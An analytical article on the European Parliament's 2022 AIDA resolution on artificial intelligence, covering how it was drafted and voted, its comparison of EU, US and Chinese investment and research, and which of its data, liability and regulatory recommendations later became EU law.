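# The European Parliament's 2022 roadmap for artificial intelligence: the AIDA report's diagnosis and recommendations

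## How the report was written and what standing it has

*Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* is a resolution that the European Parliament adopted on 3 May 2022. In it, Parliament describes what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for Europe's economy and public life, compares the European Union with the United States and China, and sets out an "EU Roadmap for AI" towards 2030. Parliament's central claim is that the EU has fallen behind, developing and investing far less in digital technology than those two countries, though its research output remains fairly competitive. Parliament warns that unless the EU moves quickly, it will have to follow standards set by others. The text first appeared as the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which a special committee sent to the full chamber that April.

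The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws and runs most EU spending programmes. Parliament, which had 705 directly elected members at the time, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, amend and vote on those proposals. Most laws need the consent of both. A law can be a regulation, which applies directly in every country, or a directive, which sets a goal that each country writes into its own law. The Member States keep control of many areas, including schools, universities and most public spending. In those areas the EU can coordinate and co-finance but can rarely tell them what to do.

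Parliament can take a position without waiting for a proposal. One of its committees can write an own-initiative report, which states Parliament's view but is not binding. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the report. Other members table amendments, and the political groups negotiate the wording. The committee then votes on the report, followed by the whole Parliament. A special committee is a temporary body for a subject that falls under several permanent committees. It investigates and reports but does not handle draft laws.

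Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) worked from September 2020 to March 2022. *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (Pingen, 2022) lists its tasks: to explore the effect of AI on the EU economy and its sectors, to analyse how countries outside the EU approach the technology, and to set out a roadmap. Its chair was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who was also steering the AI Act, the EU's planned law on AI, through Parliament's civil liberties committee. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

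AIDA held public hearings and, between February and June 2021, produced six working papers on health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market. These subjects became the report's case studies. For each, members asked what AI offered, what could go wrong and what was holding Europe back. They also drew on more than twenty studies from Parliament's research services. AIDA took its figures from outside sources, such as the Commission, the European Investment Bank and a Deutsche Bank paper, so the comparison with the US and China depends on the accuracy of those sources.

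### From the draft to the final text

Voss's first version, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is dated 2 November 2021. According to *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2022), progressive groups received it poorly because they thought Voss had focused too much on an international contest that Europe was bound to lose. The draft was then heavily rewritten.

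Paragraph 6 shows the change of tone best. Voss had called the technology race "a fight for survival for the EU" and warned that, without swift action, Europe would become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". In the final wording, competition for technological leadership is "a priority in the EU", and the danger is "having to follow rules and standards set by others". Both versions include the demand that the EU act "swiftly and courageously".

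The committee also softened the diagnosis. The draft said the EU trailed the US and China "in virtually every category" and needed to "quadruple efforts" to catch up. The final text says it trails "in many categories", and members added that Europe is strong in industrial software and robotics. Voss had written that the EU was "on the losing side" and far from its aspiration of becoming a global leader in AI. The committee kept the phrase "far from" but reduced the aspiration to being competitive, although the roadmap chapter is still titled "Roadmap for becoming a global leader".

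A third set of edits probably mattered more, because it concerned how much of AI the law should touch. The draft described the vast majority of AI systems as "almost or even completely risk-free", found only "a very small number" of risky uses, and left firms to regulate themselves in the rest. The final text has a plain majority of systems as "low-risk" and allows that even these may need transparency rules. (Not every edit was political. The draft put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at €11 billion, which the committee corrected to €11 trillion.)

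The fight over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, is harder to follow because the official draft omits Voss's call to reform it. Parliament limits the length of such texts, so Voss had to cut many of his recommendations. He put the full version on his own website and announced that he would table the missing paragraphs as amendments. In the full version, he asked for "a limited revision of the GDPR" that would replace or reinterpret several of its main concepts. These included purpose limitation (an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it collected them for) and data minimisation (it may collect no more than those purposes require). Voss argued that such rules fit badly with systems that learn from large amounts of data, and wanted to replace minimisation with "data sovereignty", under which users would decide what happens to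 their data.

Members debated the amendments on 13 January 2022, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination* records that the groups differed over how the coming AI rules should fit with the GDPR. The committee dropped Voss's calls for GDPR reform at the insistence of left and centre members, as Bertuzzi reported, and aligned the wording with the EU's existing data strategy. For example, the official draft had blamed the GDPR itself for delaying medical research through extra legal steps and limits on the use of health data, but the final text calls only for the regulation's "efficient and uniform application". The Commission later revived the idea of reforming the GDPR.

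The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), one batch of the at least 1,108 amendments that members tabled, shows how the groups reached their compromises. In paragraph 104 of the draft, on who should supervise the new AI laws, Voss preferred a board of national regulators and EU bodies to a "costly new EU Agency for AI". Members proposed nine rival rewrites. One group of Socialists wanted the agency. The Greens struck out the preference for a board and named no alternative. Several liberals "strongly" preferred a board and wanted industry represented on it, while Voss and his EPP colleagues proposed to admit business, research and civil society groups without voting rights. The final report keeps only one short sentence, calling for consistent coordination and enforcement across the EU. That sentence resembles the opening of the liberals' amendment and mentions neither the board nor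 the agency.

Voss still kept much of what he wanted. The final text retains his stress on the benefits of AI and his demand that new digital laws take the form of regulations. According to Bertuzzi, Voss also secured rules that scale with risk, the use of AI by law enforcement, and regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under a regulator's supervision. The Greens helped him on sandboxes by tabling almost the same paragraph. The draft had also endorsed police use of real-time facial recognition in select locations, but the negotiators left facial recognition out because it was too contentious.

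Voss also kept using the slogan. Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) reported that he spoke of "digital colonies" in the plenary debate in May. That may be why the phrase appears in The Brussels Times' *The EU is losing the AI race, says report adopted by MEPs*, which wrongly attributes the warning to the adopted report.

### The votes

AIDA adopted the text on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Every EPP, Socialist, liberal and Green member who voted supported it, as did two members outside any group. Both members of The Left voted against. The three members of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and the three from the far-right Identity and Democracy group abstained. The groups split in much the same way in the plenary vote on 3 May, when Parliament adopted the text by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.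 The figures by group come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 22 | 2 | 34 |
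| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| The Left | 0 | 26 | 8 |
| Outside any group | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 495 | 34 | 102 |

The supporters had different reasons. Renew Europe (2022) wanted common European rules so that the EU could set global standards. The EPP wanted flexible rules that spared small firms needless paperwork, according to the EPP Group's *Artificial Intelligence can increase European productivity by 11 to 37% by 2035*. Damian Boeselager, a Green, was pleased with the language on giving researchers and start-ups access to training data.

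The other side's reasons are unclear. Neither The Left nor the ECR seems to have published an explanation of its vote, and the amendments give few clues. On the supervision of AI laws, for instance, The Left accepted Voss's board and only removed the Commission's expert group on AI from its membership. The "digital colony" passage cannot be the reason, since it was no longer in the text at either vote. Events between March and May cannot be the reason either, because all three dissenting groups had already taken the same position in committee.

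### What the report contains

The report has five chapters. The first, a short introduction, argues that action is urgent. The second covers the six case studies and ends with the obstacles common to all of them: overlapping laws, a fragmented market, bureaucracy, weak digital infrastructure and skills, and too little money for research. The third compares the EU with the US and China on regulation, market position and investment. The fourth is the roadmap, which takes up 173 of the report's 304 paragraphs. The fifth is a conclusion titled "an urgent call for action!"

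The roadmap has seven parts:

- (a) A favourable regulatory environment would come from EU-wide rules that scale with the risk of each use of AI, and from easier access to data.
- (b) Completing the digital single market means removing the national differences that stop digital goods, services and data from moving under one set of rules.
- (c) Digital green infrastructure covers broadband, fibre, 5G and computing capacity, which Parliament wants to be climate-neutral by 2030.
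- (d) The "ecosystem of excellence" is about digital skills, AI talent and research.
- (e) The "ecosystem of trust" concerns public acceptance of AI and its use in government and health care.
- (f) Industrial strategy takes in investment, support for small firms and start-ups, and alliances with like-minded countries.
- (g) Security ranges from policing and cybersecurity to cyber defence and the military use of AI.

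Parliament argues that people will trust and accept AI if the law protects their rights, at work as well as in public, and if public services set a good example. It therefore wants public administrations to adopt AI faster. The draft had even set a target of up to 80% of EU citizens using online government services within five years. There is some tension in this argument, because wider use is supposed both to result from trust and to create it. In the case studies, members were blunter about uses that destroy trust. They condemned covert AI surveillance of employees as an abuse of the right to privacy, and rejected any scoring of citizens by public authorities as contrary to European values.

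The committee changed the security part considerably and removed "and military deterrence" from its title. Voss had suggested that the EU consider using AI for "cyber counter-strikes against repeat offenders". The final text says only that cyber defence works better with some offensive means, within international law. Voss had also wanted to exempt military AI from civilian legislation because he feared overregulation would put Europe at a disadvantage. Members kept this separation, and the AI Act excludes systems that serve purely military purposes. But members added that any military use must remain under strict human control, and they called for negotiations on a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons. On cybersecurity, they asked for common requirements across all product groups, which the EU largely enacted in the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. They also asked ENISA, the EU's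 cybersecurity agency, to assess risks sector by sector, starting with the most sensitive uses of AI.

### What legal weight it carries

The roadmap has no legal force. Parliament has a stronger instrument in Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a majority of all members request a specific legislative proposal and requires the Commission to give reasons if it declines. AIDA instead used the ordinary own-initiative procedure, which officials told Bertuzzi goes no further than a political message. The procedure has not changed since. When Parliament adopted another report begun by Voss, on AI and copyright, COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) noted that it had no immediate legal consequences either.

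Parliament concedes a second limit in paragraph 120: even the EU lacks the legislative power to carry out the whole roadmap, because some of those powers belong to the Member States. It therefore recommends high-level political talks and cites as a model the Lisbon agenda of 2000, in which EU leaders promised to make Europe the world's most competitive knowledge economy within ten years. Parliament credits that agenda, "despite the criticism", with guiding EU policy for two decades and keeping governments under pressure to reform. Voss made the same comparison on his website.

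The Lisbon agenda is an awkward precedent. The EU's goal of spending 3% of its output on research and development came out of that process, but the report puts the actual figure for 2020 at 2.32%. The Lisbon agenda also began with a commitment from heads of government, which AIDA never had. The committee then weakened the means of follow-up inside Parliament. Voss's draft assigned each part of the roadmap to named permanent committees and asked for a new digital committee with legislative powers. The final text only calls on the Commission, the Member States and Parliament's "relevant committees" to follow up.

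Under a 2010 agreement with Parliament, the Commission should report in writing, within three months, what it has done about the requests in a resolution. Searches found no such reply to the AIDA resolution. The roadmap's influence is also hard to judge from later laws, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act, the Data Governance Act and the EU's digital targets for 2030 before Voss finished his draft.

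## Where the report placed Europe against the United States and China

In its three-part comparison (paragraphs 98 to 119), the European Parliament concludes that the US leads overall and that China, far behind a few years earlier, "is quickly catching up". It puts the EU ahead only on regulation, although members had amended the draft to mention the EU's strengths in industrial software and robotics.

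Europe led on regulation only in its plans, because the AI Act was still a proposal in May 2022. Parliament hoped that writing the first general law on AI would let the EU set standards for other countries to copy. The US regulated sector by sector, under ten broad principles that each agency could interpret in its own field, and Parliament expected it to remain "market-driven". China had a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and, in Parliament's view, used its investments abroad to spread its surveillance technology and technical standards. Parliament mentioned only in passing that China had already introduced rules on recommender systems, the software that picks what users see next.

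Parliament notes that many of the 100 leading AI companies have their headquarters in the US and only a few in the EU, but it gives no number for China. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021) cites a ranking of the top 100 AI start-ups by the research firm CB Insights, which lists 65 from the US and six from China, only one more than the five from countries that are now in the EU.

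The claim about robotics has some support. *Artificial intelligence, blockchain and the future of Europe* (Verbeek and Lundqvist, 2021), a study by advisers at the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, cites an index of how much each region specialises in different branches of AI. Europe scored above the world average in robotics and AI services. But because the index measures specialisation, a region with little AI activity overall can still score well.

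### The investment figures

Parliament drew its numbers from studies that define AI, investment and the EU differently. It used a Deutsche Bank note of March 2020 for public spending. Its total for EU investment matches the estimate in *AI Watch* (Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski, 2021), a study from the Commission's research centre. Parliament names no source for the venture capital figures, but they match those of Castro and McLaughlin when converted at $1.14 to the euro.

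| Measure | Parliament's figures | Data year | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly equity investment in AI and blockchain | EU 7% of €25 billion (€1.75 billion); US and China together over 80% | About 2019 | Verbeek and Lundqvist |
| Venture capital and private equity in AI | US €12.6 billion, China €4.9 billion, EU €2.8 billion | 2019 | Probably Castro and McLaughlin |
| Yearly public investment in AI | US €5.1 billion, China up to €6.8 billion, EU €1 billion | 2018 for the EU | Deutsche Bank |
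| Total EU investment in AI | €7.9–9 billion | 2019 | Dalla Benetta and colleagues |
| Yearly EU investment gap in AI and blockchain | €5–10 billion | 2019 | Verbeek and Lundqvist |

The two measures of private investment seem inconsistent. The EU's €2.8 billion in venture capital is about 14% of the €20.3 billion that the three powers raised in total, twice the 7% in the equity figures.

Most of the difference comes from how the studies treated the United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020. Castro and McLaughlin counted it as part of the EU, and British firms raised 57% of the EU's money in 2019. Without them, the EU's share falls from 14% to about 6%. Verbeek and Lundqvist counted the UK separately. Their 2019 totals are €17.9 billion for the US, €4.5 billion for China and €1.9 billion for the remaining 27 EU countries, which gives the EU a similar share, 8% of the three-way total.

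They still differ on the amounts. Verbeek and Lundqvist used the Preqin database and included blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Castro and McLaughlin used CB Insights, left blockchain out, and filled in missing deal sizes with each region's median. Blockchain made up about a tenth of the Preqin total, too little to explain why the Preqin figure for the US is €5 billion higher. The databases probably differ in which companies they count as AI companies, since no standard classification exists. CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* includes mergers and reaches nearly $40 billion worldwide for 2019, with 64% going to US companies. The UK's share also varies. In *Investments in AI startups rise to USD 4.7 billion in Europe* (2020), France is slightly ahead of the UK, which has only a quarter of the European total.

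The investment gap between the US and the EU has since widened in absolute terms, but the ratio has barely changed. Euronews (2026) puts yearly venture investment in AI at $60–70 billion in the US and $7–8 billion in the EU. The US therefore invests roughly eight to ten times as much, compared with nine times in the Preqin figures for 2019. The absolute difference has grown from €16 billion to more than $50 billion a year. China also remains far behind the US, with $9.3 billion in private AI investment in 2024 against $109.1 billion, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. But Chinese developers have shown that they can compete with less money. After the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, ING's *AI Monthly* observed that a country can quickly lose its lead even to rivals without huge sums of money.

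### What the "investment gap" measures

Verbeek and Lundqvist calculated that the EU would have to invest €5–10 billion more a year to match its competitors, chiefly the US. This figure does not measure how much funding promising European firms seek and fail to get.

The higher estimate of the equity shortfall starts from the median investment in an AI firm in 2019, which was $10 million in the US and $2.9 million in the EU. It multiplies the difference by the number of small AI firms in the EU that had ever received funding. Adding the same calculation for blockchain brings the total to €7.5 billion. This assumes that all 1,232 firms could put a US-sized investment to good use in the same year. Repeating the calculation separately for firms at each stage of growth gives only €4.4 billion.

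The study's lower estimate, €3.2 billion, assumes that AI and blockchain receive the same share of all venture capital in the EU as in the US, adjusted for the size of the two markets. The study then adds missing loans, which it estimates at €0.2 billion to €2.8 billion. It presents the result as an approximation, but Parliament repeats the range without explaining the method.

According to the lower estimate, AI received 11.3% of venture capital in the EU and 13.6% in the US, so European investors were almost as willing to fund AI as American ones, but they had less money to invest overall. Large institutions such as pension funds supplied about 14% of European venture capital, compared with 35% in the US. Much of Europe's shortage of AI capital was therefore a general shortage of risk capital.

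### One billion or nine?

Paragraph 112 gives the EU's public investment in AI as €1 billion a year and the EU's investment in 2019 as €7.9–9 billion. Both figures can be right, because the larger one includes private money and uses a much wider definition. For the larger figure, Dalla Benetta and colleagues counted spending on technology, skills, data, equipment and changes to how firms work. Skills and labour made up about half of the total, and research and development only 10%. The public sector paid 41%, or €3.2–3.7 billion. The wider definition, along with a year's growth, probably explains why this is still more than €1 billion.

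The estimated total also changed between studies. In a later study from the same *AI Watch* series, Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) estimated €12.7–16 billion for 2020, up 20–28% from 2019. These figures imply a 2019 total of at least €9.9 billion, which is above the range Parliament quoted.

Only the €1 billion is comparable with the American and Chinese figures, and even that comparison is doubtful. Castro and McLaughlin put US government spending on AI research in the 2020 fiscal year at $1.1 billion for civilian work and roughly $4 billion for defence. If the EU's €1 billion was mostly civilian, as its research programme was, the two civilian budgets were about equal and US defence spending accounts for Parliament's five-to-one ratio. For China, Castro and McLaughlin found estimates between $2 billion and $8 billion for 2018, all of which rest on several assumptions.

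More recently, ING repeated a Commission estimate that the EU invests 4% of what the United States does. ING does not make clear whether this covers government money alone, so the estimate cannot show that the gap in public investment has grown.

### Research, patents and use

Parliament says Europe produces 26% of high-value research publications on AI but accounts for only 7% of the businesses that patent in the field. Four of the top 30 patent applicants were European. Parliament gives no year or source for these figures.

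Other data support the contrast between good research and weak commercial results, but the research lead was already shrinking. According to Castro and McLaughlin, the EU's share of the world's AI papers fell from nearly 29% in 2015 to 23% in 2018, when China overtook it. Without the UK, it was 19%. European papers received more citations than Chinese papers but fewer than American ones.

The EU was well behind the US in AI patents, but its position against China depended on the measure. By 2018, the EU had 1,074 international patent applications in AI, almost as many as China's 1,085, while the US had 1,863. Among highly cited AI patents, the EU had 2,985, well ahead of China's 691 but far behind the US total of 28,031. *AI for Europe*, a newer slide deck from thinktank.vision, shows a similar contrast. It puts research in Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, at a level similar to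 that of the US, but commercial applications at close to zero.

Parliament also says that Europe lags in using AI. It cites Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which found that 7% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2020. But Parliament gives no equivalent figure for the US or China, and Castro and McLaughlin's data show a gap only with China. In 2018, firms that were adopting AI employed 44 million people in the EU and 36 million in the US, roughly a fifth of the workforce in each. In China they employed 252 million, about a third.

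AI use has grown quickly since. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms in the same size class used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, although it has changed its survey questions since 2020. The EU wants 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A firm that only rents online storage could count towards that target without using AI, so the gap between 20% and 75% overstates how far the EU has to go.

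### Why Parliament thought Europe trailed

Parliament attributes Europe's lag first to its fragmented market. American and Chinese firms start in a large home market with one set of rules, while a European firm faces 27 national AI strategies, overlapping EU laws and national authorities that interpret the same law differently. This fragmentation makes it harder to expand across borders and to gather enough good data to train AI systems. Capital is also scarcer in Europe, so successful founders move to the US or sell their companies to American ones.

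This was a common view. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) had already named fragmentation and the difficulty of attracting talent and foreign investment. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since these studies mostly list Europe's disadvantages and do not test which ones matter.

Fragmentation may well slow European firms, but a rough comparison with Britain shows that it cannot be the whole explanation. In April 2020 Britain had 14.7 funded AI and blockchain firms per million workers, according to Verbeek and Lundqvist, against 5.7 in the EU and 18.2 in the US, although its firms had developed in the same single market and under the same data protection law as firms in France and Germany. Canada, whose home market is far smaller than the EU's, had 11.6. English and access to London's investors probably helped Britain.

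The argument about data has the weakest evidence. Castro and McLaughlin admit there is no straightforward way to measure how much data a country has available for AI, so they use substitutes such as mobile payments and broadband subscriptions, of which the EU had more than the US. These may matter to a firm that predicts what customers will buy, but much less for language models, which learn largely from public web text that developers in any country can collect, within the limits of copyright and privacy law.

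The shortage of capital is better documented, but it may be partly a result of Europe's weakness in software. According to the thinktank.vision slides, EU firms spend the same share of their sales on research and development as US firms, but Europe has a much smaller software sector, while American firms built their lead in AI on decades of private research. Castro and McLaughlin also cite the investment firm Index Ventures, which found that US companies spend more than twice as much on business software as European ones. A European start-up that sells to businesses therefore often has to succeed in America first. On this account, more venture capital would help less than Parliament hoped, unless European companies also bought more software.

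Parliament also discussed AI's electricity use mainly as a climate problem and missed energy supply as a constraint on AI investment, which now looks important. Oxford Economics' *No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth* (2026) names limits on energy supply and planning as the reasons Europe is unlikely to match the American boom.

### What Parliament took AI to be

Paragraphs 15 and 16 describe the AI in this comparison as just a tool for making recommendations and predictions, able to handle only "clearly defined tasks in domain-specific niches", such as playing chess or recognising images. Parliament called general AI and superintelligence hypothetical and doubted whether anyone could build them.

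The report's description of existing AI was already out of date when Parliament voted. In 2020 the American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and write simple code without separate training for each task. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, less than seven months after the vote. Today a single model can write software, prove new theorems and work through long tasks on its own. The Bundesbank speech *Already Here, Not Yet Everywhere* treats it as given that AI is "not confined to a single use case" and compares it to the steam engine. General AI is no longer a remote hypothesis either. Leading developers expect it within years, and the final AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models.

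Parliament's mistake of treating AI as a collection of narrow tools affects its comparison of the regions. A few general models can do much of the work of those tools, so it matters a great deal who can train them, and Parliament had no measure of that. Numbers of small firms, patents and users would be reasonable measures if AI did consist of narrow tools, and Europe's strength in factory robots would then partly make up for its weaknesses. Stanford's report counted 40 notable AI models from the US in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. That count shows China's progress and Europe's weakness much more clearly than the investment figures do.

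### The objection to a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous because it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make governments less willing to cooperate, even if nobody is racing. Such language was common; the Deutsche Bank note behind Parliament's public spending figures, for example, calls AI "a two-horse race between the US and China" in an extract on ugebrev.dk.

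It is also hard to tell the contestants in the race apart, as Parliament concedes in paragraph 98, because most technology companies have customers, shareholders, employees and suppliers in many countries. The software company Collibra, for instance, started in Brussels and moved to New York. A ranking must count it as either European or American, although people on both sides of the Atlantic may benefit from the company.

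For most indicators, Castro and McLaughlin divide a fixed number of points among the three regions, so one can gain only if another loses. A region can therefore improve and still lose points. European AI firms raised more money in 2019 than in the two previous years combined, but the EU's total score slipped from 23.5 to 23.3 out of 100. Castro and McLaughlin conclude that the EU "continues to fall behind". China's score fell slightly more, from 32.3 to 32.0, yet they say China is closing the gap in important areas.

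Another objection, an economic one, is that countries can benefit from using AI that others have built. The think tank Bruegel has asked whether the EU should try to catch up with the US or aim to prosper without being at the technological frontier. If the EU can prosper that way, figures on AI use matter more than shares of venture capital.

Europe may not be free to stay out of the contest, however. Sahin and Barker (2021), in *Europe's Capacity to Act in the Global Tech Race*, warn that rivalry between the US and China could force other countries to take sides. ECFR's *Harnessing artificial intelligence* goes further and envisages stronger powers using AI against Europe. These risks are a good reason to worry about dependence on foreign technology. Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski (2026), economists at the EIB, find that the EU still relies on imports despite investing heavily in digital infrastructure.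 The risks are a weaker reason to rank regions by investment or patents. It would be more useful to test how well European hospitals, companies and ministries could cope if a foreign supplier cut them off, but Parliament's comparison has no indicator for that.

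## Recommendations on rules, data and digital infrastructure, and what followed

The first three parts of the roadmap (paragraphs 121 to 193) deal with fragmented rules, the shortage of usable data, and the networks and computers that AI needs. Many of these paragraphs back laws that the Commission had already proposed. The requests that went beyond existing plans are a better test of the roadmap, and the EU has met fewer of them.

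| What Parliament asked for | Main follow-up | First proposed | Position in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI law based on risk | AI Act | April 2021 | In force; most high-risk duties postponed | Already proposed |
| Clear rights to jointly created data | Data Act | February 2022 | Applies since September 2025 | Already proposed |
| Less dependence on foreign chips | Chips Act | February 2022 | In force since September 2023 | Already proposed |
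| Shared data spaces | European Health Data Space | 3 May 2022, the day of the vote | In force; most research access starts in 2029 | Already planned |
| Updated definition of "product" | Revised Product Liability Directive | September 2022 | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Later match |
| Uniform GDPR enforcement | Regulation on cross-border GDPR cases | July 2023 | Adopted; applies from April 2027 | Later match |
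| Decentralised computing | AI gigafactories | 2025 | Tender open | Other way |
| Better enforcement of the existing GDPR | Proposal to amend the GDPR | November 2025 | Under negotiation | Other way |
| Strict liability and insurance for high-risk AI | AI liability directive, which had neither | September 2022 | Withdrawn in 2025 | Not met |
| Climate-neutral digital infrastructure by 2030 | Reporting duties only | – | No binding requirement | Not met |

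### Rules and liability

The EU has largely met the European Parliament's demand for regulations instead of directives. Every law in the table is a regulation except the two liability directives. But countries may still apply a regulation differently, as Parliament complained they did with the GDPR.

The AI Act is close to what Parliament described, mainly because members already had the Commission's draft. They wanted the legal duties attached to a system to depend on its use and on how severe and irreversible the harm could be. They also wanted developers of high-risk systems to keep secure logs and build in "stop buttons" so that a person could halt the system. The Act contains versions of both duties, and it obliges every Member State to set up or join a regulatory sandbox. It differs from the report in its treatment of general-purpose models, because after ChatGPT's release lawmakers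 added duties for developers of these models that apply however customers use them.

On 16 June 2026 Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of a year. The ECR abstained because it wanted more simplification, while the Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) stresses that the law keeps its main provisions and its risk-based approach. The text does keep them, but people affected by high-risk systems will not have the protection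 of the postponed duties until the new dates.

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which set out in practical terms how developers can comply, were not ready. Parliament had asked the Commission in paragraph 124 to speed up its requests to the standards bodies. The Commission sent its request for the AI Act only in May 2023, and the bodies then missed their 2025 deadline.

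Parliament's recommendations on liability had the least success. In paragraph 146, it proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems liable for harm even when they were not at fault, with compulsory insurance. Operators of other AI systems would be liable only if at fault, but courts would presume fault unless the operator could show that it had taken due care. Parliament argued that victims often cannot prove what went wrong because AI systems are opaque, change through updates and involve many companies. It had asked for much the same regime in October 2020, in an earlier report by Voss, that time using its stronger right under Article 225 to request a law.

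The Commission's draft AI liability directive included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance. It would only have helped victims to obtain evidence and to link a company's fault to the harm. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Voss, who was steering it through Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. The revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person can claim compensation for an injury or damaged property without proving that anyone was careless. But someone unfairly refused a loan by an AI system cannot claim under it.

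### How a shortage of data holds back AI

In paragraphs 147 to 159, Parliament gives two reasons why European developers lack training data. The first is that large companies hold much of the data and restrict access, so start-ups and researchers cannot obtain or license what they need. The companies with the data can then build better AI, and their dominance spreads from one market to the next. Small firms have too little bargaining power to solve this through contracts alone.

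The second reason is legal uncertainty. Suppose a carmaker has driving records that mix technical readings with details about drivers. It can remove the names and share the rest, but it may not know whether the law treats the result as anonymous. If it doesn't, the GDPR still applies and the carmaker risks a fine. Parliament notes that not sharing data is therefore still the best option for many AI researchers and companies.

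To address the first problem, Parliament wanted data spaces, in which organisations in one sector exchange data under common rules. It also wanted open formats and software interfaces that let one company's systems read another's data, and it wanted governments to publish their most valuable datasets in machine-readable form, ideally for free. It asked for clearer competition rules because firms that pool data could form a cartel. The Commission added guidance on data pools to its competition guidelines in 2023.

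The Data Act is the most direct response to the request for clearer rights. The owner of a connected tractor or factory machine can now obtain the data the machine generates and have it passed to another company. The Act also voids unfair contract terms that one company imposes on another and makes it easier to switch cloud providers. It could help a firm that predicts when machines will break down, but it gives AI companies no general right to other people's data.

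The European Health Data Space is the most developed of the data spaces and the only one with its own law. Hospitals and other holders of health records will have to make them available inside secure computer systems for approved research, including training algorithms. Patients can opt out. Most of this access begins only in March 2029, so the law has not yet eased any shortage of training data.

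Parliament also welcomed GAIA-X, a Franco-German initiative to link European cloud providers into one network. GAIA-X has produced technical specifications and compliance labels, but it runs no cloud service, and several American providers joined it. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European companies had about 15% of the European cloud market. Common standards may still help data spaces, but they have not given Europe a large cloud industry.

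### Anonymous data and data abroad

To reduce the legal doubt, Parliament asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, for practical guidance with a checklist of all the conditions that make data sufficiently anonymous. But Parliament warned in the same paragraph that anonymisation cannot fully protect privacy, because experiments have shown that modern AI systems can re-identify people. For instance, a record without a name may still contain a rare combination of age, postcode and illness that a system can match with another dataset. A checklist could therefore clarify a company's legal obligations without preventing re-identification.

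Parliament wanted more research into ways of training AI without exposing personal data, such as cryptography and synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real records. The European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on anonymity in AI models in December 2024 and draft guidance on pseudonymisation a month later, but neither was the full checklist Parliament had requested. The new regulation on cross-border enforcement sets deadlines and common procedures for national authorities. This is close to what Parliament requested, although it comes five years after the vote.

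Parliament also opposed most data localisation rules, which require companies to keep data within a territory. It made a wide exception for rules that protect fundamental rights or serve the EU's interests. It asked for a replacement for the Privacy Shield, the agreement on data transfers to the United States that the EU's Court of Justice had struck down in 2020. The Commission approved a new framework in July 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in 2025.

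### The dispute over reforming the GDPR

The committee had cut Voss's call to revise the GDPR, but the Commission proposed changes to the law in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus package also covers cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving for business at €5 billion by 2029. The AI Act changes are now law, but the GDPR changes are not.

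The most disputed change concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and anyone with the key can reverse the process. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Commission wanted to establish that data is not necessarily personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. A company without the key could then train AI on the data without being subject to the GDPR. The Commission also wanted to make clear that companies may train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", an existing legal ground that requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned.

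The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on 21 October. They refused to change the definition of personal data but kept the legitimate interest rule. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) calls this legal basis rather shaky and notes that people would keep their right to object. The Council also wants the Data Protection Board to give technical and legal advice so that countries treat pseudonymisation and anonymisation consistently. Parliament requested much the same in 2022.

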